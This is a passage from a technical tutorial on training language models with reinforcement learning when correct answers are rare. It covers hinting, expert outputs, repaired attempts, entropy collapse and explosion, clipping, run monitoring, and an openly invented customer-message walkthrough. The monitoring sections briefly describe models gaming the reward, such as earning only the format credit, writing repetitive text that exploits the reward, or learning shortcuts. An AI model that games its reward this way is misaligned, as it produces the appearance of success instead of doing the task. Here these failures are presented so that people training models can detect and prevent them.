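If the model does badly when given 60% of a solution, the next hint will be between 60% and 100%. If it then does well with 80%, the next hint will be between 0% and 80%. The program gives no hint 10% of the time, because the model won't have one during testing.

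The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3 base models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Task and model | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning | AdaBack | SFT, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1B | 7.9% | 36.7% | 39.2% | 43.2% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 63.7% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K in base 7, 3B | 4.9% | 45.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Two GSM8K problems joined, 3B | 0.0% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 42.2% |
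| MATH, 3B | 15.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

AdaBack far outperformed reinforcement learning alone on tasks where reinforcement learning alone had barely worked, but it usually beat supervised training followed by reinforcement learning by only a few points. It didn't help when the model could soon solve nearly all the training problems without it, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. It also adapts less well to very large datasets, because each problem comes up too rarely for the method to find the right hint length for it.

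The result was clearer on an artificial task in which the model received 16 bits and had to write 16 pairs of bits. The first bit in each pair could be anything, but the second had to show whether the number of 1s so far, among the input bits and the model's own choices, was odd or even. Random answers are right once in 65,536 attempts on average. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a valid format earned 0.1. After supervised training on 1,024 examples, ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, while AdaBack solved the task in under 700 iterations. R3, a method that mixed hints of all lengths from the start, had reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

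POPE may not need to shorten its hints because its model writes long solutions and returns to earlier steps. AdaBack's models write shorter answers, which give them less chance to go back.

### Making hints from rare successes

If nobody has written a solution to a problem, sampling many times from a model may produce one. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and used the text before each cut as a hint. They then trained on the three hinted versions of each problem together with the original.

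This method, PrefixRL, reached a training accuracy 45 percentage points higher than supervised training on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. It also reached the same reward with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Hints from a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, worked about equally well.

In a separate test, training only on hinted problems eventually improved performance without hints, though more slowly when all the hints were very long. The model could also abandon a poor approach suggested by a hint. On one problem, more than half the hints mentioned a particular theorem, but the model used it less as training went on and switched to another that it had rarely tried before.

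For the refund task, finding one correct solution would take about 9,500 samples on average, but the company would need to do this only once per problem.

### Adding an expert's output to the group

A training program can also put a complete correct solution into a GRPO group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which compares seven outputs from the model being trained with one from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so if the model's seven outputs all fail, DeepSeek-R1's output has an advantage of +0.875 and the others have −0.125. If three of the seven succeed, the advantage of DeepSeek-R1's output falls to +0.5, so the model imitates it less as it improves.

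The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained sampled the outputs, so an expert's outputs need a correction. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the importance ratio, which is the trained model's probability for the token divided by the expert's. LUFFY sets the expert's probability to 1 because existing solution datasets seldom record it and the two models may tokenize text differently. The ratio then equals the trained model's probability.

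This correction brings back the vanishing gradient. If the model gives the expert's token a probability of 0.0001, the token's weight is 0.0001, compared with 1 in supervised fine-tuning. LUFFY partly offsets this by replacing the ratio $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the weight on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ from $\pi$ to $0.1\pi/(\pi+0.1)^2$.

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Weight with the ratio alone | Weight in LUFFY |
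|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The change moves weight from tokens the model already favours to less likely ones. But it increases the weight of the rarest tokens at most tenfold, so the model would still learn the billing message far more slowly from LUFFY than from a labelled example. LUFFY suits long solutions better, since many of their tokens are already reasonably likely under the model. With the ratio alone, the model improved quickly at first, then levelled off and ended no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

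On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1% with LUFFY, 45.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2% with reinforcement learning after a supervised phase. On three tests outside mathematics, the averages were 57.8%, 57.3% and 44.8%, respectively. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of problems, the reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

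The method depends on suitable expert solutions. Qu's team couldn't get it to train stably on their hard problems using human solutions, and PrefixRL scored higher than it did on held-out mathematics tests.

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's solution only as a hint. The model samples every token that the update trains, so the method needs no importance ratio to correct for the expert. If all the model's outputs fail, the program searches for an opening part of the solution that produces a mixture of successes and failures. It starts with the first half of the solution, then lengthens the hint if every output fails or shortens it if every output succeeds.

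On NuminaMath-CoT problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 64.7% accuracy with BREAD, 47.5% with GRPO and 53.7% with supervised training followed by GRPO. Adding the expert's whole solution to every group helped GRPO, but less than BREAD did. On MATH problems, BREAD (84.3%) was no better than supervised training followed by GRPO (84.6%). Zhang and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to follow an expert's reasoning even when most of it is in the prompt.

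### Repairing a failed attempt

LatentRevise requires only the correct final answer. It keeps the first 80% of a failed solution as a draft. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. LatentRevise adjusts the draft's embeddings in ten steps, leaving the model's parameters fixed. These adjustments aim to make the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely, while keeping the draft close to ordinary language.

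The model then writes a new ending. If it reaches the correct answer, the program converts each adjusted embedding back to the nearest token and adds the repaired solution to the group. This method produced at least one success on about 40% of the problems that the smaller test model had always failed.

Guo and colleagues compared the method with larger groups in the experiment described earlier, which trained each model only on problems it had failed 32 times. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

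| Model | Measure | GRPO, groups of 16 | LatentRevise, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | One attempt | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32 attempts | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | One attempt | 21.0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32 attempts | 58.9% | 65.1% |

Training the smaller model took 7.2 hours with LatentRevise, 9.6 hours with groups of 16 and 5.8 hours with groups of eight.

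The program uses the correct answer while adjusting the draft, so a repaired solution may contain a clue to the answer instead of sound reasoning. Limiting each adjustment to the direction of real tokens reduces this risk. Without that limit, the smaller model's score with 32 attempts fell to 26.1%. As with filtered examples for a warm start, someone should read some of the repaired solutions. The model didn't sample the repaired draft in the ordinary way either, but LatentRevise leaves the training objective unchanged, with no correction like LUFFY's.

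### Sampling more outputs

Sampling larger groups requires no solutions or easier tasks, but the number of samples needed rises quickly as successes become rarer. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 samples when each succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, and about 30,000 when $p = 0.0001$.

A moderately larger group can also have a side effect. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group has mixed rewards but contains no example of a particular rare solution. If the model succeeds with probability $\mu$ overall and by the rare method with probability $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ is

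$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the probability that a group produces an update that reinforces only the common methods is 39% for groups of two, 79% for groups of eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 128 usually include the rare method. Consistent with these probabilities, moving from groups of two to groups of eight raised the model's AIME 2025 score with one attempt but lowered it with 256 attempts.

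F-GRPO gives less weight to groups with many successes. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score with 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, but the method does not help groups with no successes.

Encouraging more varied outputs didn't produce the missing successes in Qu's experiments either. An entropy bonus and a looser clipping limit both made the outputs increasingly random without noticeably increasing the number of hard problems solved. Training for pass@k did worse than ordinary training, and the results got worse as $k$ increased.

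### Discarding groups with equal rewards

DAPO drops groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples other prompts to fill the batch, a method called dynamic sampling. This avoids computing empty updates and keeps the number of useful groups steady. However, sampling the dropped groups still takes computation, and the model learns nothing from their prompts.

Skipping prompts that the model never solves can exclude much of the data. On the DAPO training set, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in 32 attempts at each. When Guo's team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a version of that set, average accuracy with one attempt per test problem was 31.0% for the DAPO method, 32.8% for GRPO and 35.8% for LatentRevise. Skipped prompts should stay in the training set so that the model can try them again as it improves.

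### What each method requires

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Tasks that need the same skill and that the model sometimes solves | The model may learn a shortcut, or neglect the hard tasks |
| Hints from written solutions | A solution to each problem that the model can follow | The skill may not transfer when the hint is missing |
| Hints from rare successes | Heavy sampling before training | Finds nothing if the true success probability is zero |
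| Expert outputs in the group | Complete solutions, preferably in a similar style | Unstable if they differ too much from the model's own outputs |
| Repaired attempts | The correct answer and access to the model's embeddings | The reasoning may be unsound |
| Larger groups | More computation throughout training | Too expensive when successes are very rare |
| Discarding equal groups | Nothing extra | Leaves the hardest prompts untaught |

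For the refund task, it makes sense to start with easier cases, because the company can generate refunds with two, three or five steps and calculate the answers automatically. If success on ten-step refunds stays at zero, the company can add hints from its staff's worked calculations. Larger groups become worthwhile once the success probability reaches about 1%, when a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success.

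## Monitoring the run and testing the model without its training aids

A run with plenty of successes to learn from can still fail later. Verma reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 training steps before the reward visibly drops. In one set of search-agent runs, the number of search steps per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. If the company saves the model frequently, it can go back to a version from before the damage.

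### What to log

The company should log the held-out loss, entropy, parse rate and share of mixed groups during the supervised phase, and then at every step once reinforcement learning starts.

| Signal | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with all outputs wrong | Rising | Outputs are degenerating, or the new prompts are too hard |
| Groups with all outputs right | Rising | The model has learned these prompts and needs harder ones |
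| Parse rate without the mask | Low while masked accuracy rises | The model depends on the mask |
| Each reward component | Format rises, correctness doesn't | The model is earning the secondary reward only |
| Entropy | Steady fall, with more equal groups | The outputs are losing variety |
| Entropy | Sharp rise, with falling reward | The outputs are becoming random |
| Length | Rising while accuracy is flat | Padding or loops |
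| Repeated four-token sequences | Rising | Loops |
| Distance from the reference model | Sudden jump | A flaw in the reward, or an unstable update |

Every 20 steps or so, the company should also measure accuracy on held-out messages. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy.

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or the KL divergence from the reference model exceeds about 0.5, but presents these thresholds as starting points. Both would raise false alarms for the customer-message model. If the model correctly gives one label a probability of 0.99, its entropy is at most about 0.07. If 90% of its outputs are labels, its divergence from the original model is at least 6.7 on the first token, because the original gave labels a probability of only 0.0004.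 The model saved after the warm start is a better reference for measuring divergence.

Average entropy can also fall without any loss of variety. Suppose correct outputs have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, the average falls from 0.35 to 0.25, even though the entropy of each kind of output stays the same. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods at two model sizes and found higher entropy in wrong outputs in all 12 cases. The ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. Logging entropy separately for right and wrong outputs avoids this confusion.

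### How entropy collapses

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. An update with an advantage of +1 lowers the entropy by 0.04 (per unit of learning rate) if the model sampled the likely token, and raises it by 0.36 if it sampled the unlikely one. The model samples the likely token nine times as often, so these effects cancel on average if advantages are unrelated to probability. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, which is normal once a model is often right.

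A fall in entropy can lead to further falls. As the outputs become more alike, more groups have equal rewards, and the model samples fewer alternatives that might do better. In Verma's first search-agent run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. Starting with low entropy makes this worse. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, the entropy gap between the versions with the shortest and longest supervised training grew from 4.3-fold at step 10 of reinforcement learning to 12.3-fold at step 400, measured at its widest.

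The harm from low entropy may not show up in single attempts. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either one or four updates per batch of outputs. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update and 0.018 with four. The model trained with four updates had slightly higher average accuracy on five mathematics tests (45.0% against 44.1%), but it solved a smaller share of problems within 64 attempts (71.3% against 74.4%).

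### How entropy explodes

Too much entropy can ruin a run faster than too little. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied four combinations of model and dataset in which the reward collapsed, and entropy rose sharply each time. They estimated how much each token's update would change the entropy and blocked the updates that would raise it most, and all four runs remained stable. When they also blocked the updates that would lower entropy most, the runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500 collapsed at about step 250 instead of 500.

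The second filter also made the overall update smaller, so smaller updates alone can't explain the first filter's success. The researchers deliberately chose settings that make training collapse, with four updates per batch, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes similar late surges in small models trained as agents, often after the reward had levelled off. In one case the reward then dropped abruptly. This is a reason to stop a run once held-out accuracy stops improving.

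A run can also fail in a way that further training cannot fix. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its outputs reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. In nearly every group, all the answers then failed, so the reward gave no signal that could reverse the damage. The practical remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

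Repetition needs to be measured separately from entropy, because a loop can have low entropy while a model writing random text has high entropy. GRPO can let loops persist because its loss gives every output equal total weight, so each token in an 8,000-token loop receives a hundredth of the penalty of a token in an 80-token wrong answer. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally instead and reports better control of length. Verma warns that equal token weights also favour long correct answers over short ones, so the better choice depends on whether the excess length is in wrong or correct outputs.

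### Staying close to a reference model

For the KL penalty, Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 against gradual drift and 0.005 against repetitive text that exploits the reward.

The KL penalty also limits useful changes to the model. *DAPO* omits it because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists unstable training and limited reward gains among the drawbacks of KL constraints and entropy bonuses.

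*Degeneration-free Policy Optimization* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with PPO could stop writing natural text even with a KL penalty. Its method masks updates to tokens that might pull the policy away from the reference model, and handles increases and decreases in probability separately. Unlike the masks described earlier, this mask doesn't restrict which tokens the model can output. The method improved task scores while preserving natural text on tasks such as continuing a passage and removing toxic language. It is an early example of filtering updates token by token, but those tasks provide little evidence about long reasoning.

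### Changing the clipping limits

The usual clipping rule lets a token's probability rise by about 20% in each round of updates. *DAPO* raises this upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower limit at 20%. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 then needs about 16 rounds to reach 0.5, down from 22. *DLER* (2025) reports that the tokens held back by the upper limit are often transitional words that begin a new step of reasoning. In *DAPO*'s tests, raising the upper limit increased the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%.

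*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two clipping limits have opposite effects. The upper limit stops unlikely tokens from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit stops them from becoming even less likely, which raises it. This depends on pre-trained models concentrating their probability on a few tokens. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so changing the limits does nothing in a run that makes only one update per batch.

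A wider limit doesn't steer entropy to any particular level. In Verma's run it only delayed the collapse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that it prevented collapse in Qwen3-8B but could make entropy explode, and performance still stalled later.

### Filtering tokens by covariance

Clip-Cov targets the tokens whose updates lower entropy most. For each token, the program subtracts the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplies the two differences. A large positive product marks a token whose update would concentrate the distribution. The program removes the update for a tiny share of these tokens, about one in 5,000 in Verma's run.

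Two fixed entropy bonuses had already failed on Verma's search agent, as one was too weak to stop the collapse and the other made the outputs random. With both Clip-Cov and the wider clipping limit, entropy swung up and down before settling, falling from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. A variant without Clip-Cov also kept its entropy up, but its accuracy was erratic. A later run with Clip-Cov still failed when its responses became too short, and the 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy fell to 0.2% was also trained with Clip-Cov.

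Jin and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Method | One attempt | 64 attempts | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Wider upper limit | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| Random removal of positive updates | 44.9% | 73.1% | 0.058 |
| Entropy bonus only below a target | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
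| Positive updates weighted by entropy | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |

Randomly removing a few updates with positive advantages gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as Clip-Cov, so choosing tokens by covariance may matter mainly for variety. The last two methods adjust automatically to keep entropy near a target, which a fixed bonus can't do. All the differences in single-attempt accuracy are small.

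### Keeping rare correct answers

A model can lose rare correct answers while its overall accuracy rises. Suppose it has three possible outputs: a common correct one, a rare correct one and a wrong one. If a sampled group contains the common and wrong outputs but not the rare one, the update raises the common output's logit, lowers the wrong one's by the same amount and leaves the rare one's unchanged. The rare output then gains probability if the wrong output is more likely than the common one, and loses probability if the common one is more likely. Rare correct answers therefore lose probability mostly on prompts the model already answers well.

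F-GRPO gives less weight to prompts that the model often answers correctly. It multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-c/G)^\gamma$, where $c$ is the number of correct outputs and $G$ is the group size. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and groups of eight, the weight is 0.94 for one correct output, 0.71 for four and 0.35 for seven. Plyusov and colleagues compared F-GRPO with simpler remedies on Qwen2.5-7B.

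| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% |

A lower learning rate recovered most of what GRPO had lost in the 256-attempt score, and the KL penalty recovered more than F-GRPO did. But F-GRPO also had the best single-attempt score, and it needs no extra sampling or reference model. Each customer message has one correct label, and the risk is that the model loses its ability to label the messages it rarely gets right. Plyusov and colleagues saw this kind of loss in mazes with a single correct path, and F-GRPO reduced it.

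### Withdrawing the aids

The company should remove training aids one at a time and save a version of the model before each change. If it removes several together and accuracy falls, it can't tell which one the model still needed.

The mask can stay if the finished system will use it. Otherwise, the company can remove it for a quarter of the prompts, then half, then all, as more of the unmasked outputs parse. Within a group, either all outputs should use the mask or none should. If almost no unmasked outputs parse, the model first needs a short phase of supervised training on correct answers it gave with the mask.

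The company can reduce the share of hinted prompts once groups of responses sampled without hints include successes. A rising success rate with hints isn't enough reason to do so, since the model may only have learned to finish the partial solutions it is given.

**Graded credit.** Verma advises lowering the format weight to zero once 95% of outputs have the right format. With GRPO, however, the format credit keeps its full effect in groups with no correct answer until the weight reaches zero. Removing the credit entirely from a growing share of prompts withdraws it more gradually.

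### Testing with and without each aid

The final test should compare the starting and trained models on the same held-out prompts, both with and without each aid. If only the trained model is tested with the mask, the mask's effect will be mistaken for an effect of training. That effect can be large, as with Huang and Ontañón's game agents, which scored much lower without their masks. Graded credit doesn't affect outputs at test time, so the test should report only the share of fully correct answers. To find out whether graded credit helped, the company would need a second training run without it.

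The prompt template must also be the same in training and testing. If format errors are common in testing but absent in training, Verma suggests checking whether the training and testing programs format the prompt differently.

Small tests can give misleading scores. An accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 36 questions, compared with 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Verma chose among saved versions using about 36 questions. When the best one was retested on 500 questions per dataset, its score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on one dataset and from 41.7% to 35.0% on another. Picking the best of many noisy scores favours versions that were lucky, so the final test should use prompts that weren't used to choose the version.

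### The customer-message model from start to finish

Suppose the company has 3,000 labelled messages. It sets aside 1,000 for the final test and 200 for checks during training, and trains on the other 1,800. All the results below are invented.

| Step | Result | Decision | Sign that something needs fixing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the starting model with 6,400 outputs | Three labels, none correct; the rest is prose | Work on the format | Correct answers score zero: repair the checking program |
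| Correct the chat template and list the labels in the prompt | 20% labels, 5% correct | Add a warm start | Labels appear in a form the extractor misses: repair it |
| Train on 80 labelled examples | 60% labels, 30% correct, 55% of groups mixed | Start reinforcement learning | One label for every message: balance the examples |
| Train with the mask in both sampling and updates | Masked accuracy rises from 50% to 88%; unmasked parse rate only from 60% to 63% | Withdraw the mask | Masked accuracy stays flat: return to the warm start |
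| Continue without the mask | 99% labels, 90% correct | Run the final test | Parse rate doesn't rise: train on correct masked answers |

The unmasked parse rate barely moves in the fourth step, as expected with a mask. When the company removes the mask, about 55% of outputs are correct and most of the failures are prose. Most groups now contain both correct labels and prose, so the reward directly favours labels over prose. The company could also have skipped the mask, since more than half the groups were already mixed after the warm start.

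For comparison, the company also trains the starting model on all 1,800 labelled messages without reinforcement learning. The final test uses the improved prompt for every model.

| Model | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 25% |
| After the warm start | 30% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 91% |
| Supervised training on all 1,800 messages | 91% | 91% |

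The trained model scores almost as well without the mask as with it. Comparing the starting model without a mask to the trained model with one would suggest a gain of 86 points, but 20 of those come from the mask alone. The random-reward and format-only controls would then show how much of the remaining gain came from rewarding correct labels.

The last two models' scores are too close to separate, because each has a margin of error of about two points. The company should use the supervised model. The company already had the right answer to every training message, and supervised training used those answers directly, with no sampling, mask or reward to monitor. If the supervised model had scored 80%, the extra work of reinforcement learning might have been worthwhile.

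The refund calculations are a better use for reinforcement learning, because a program can check the final amount but nobody has written out the ten steps for thousands of cases.
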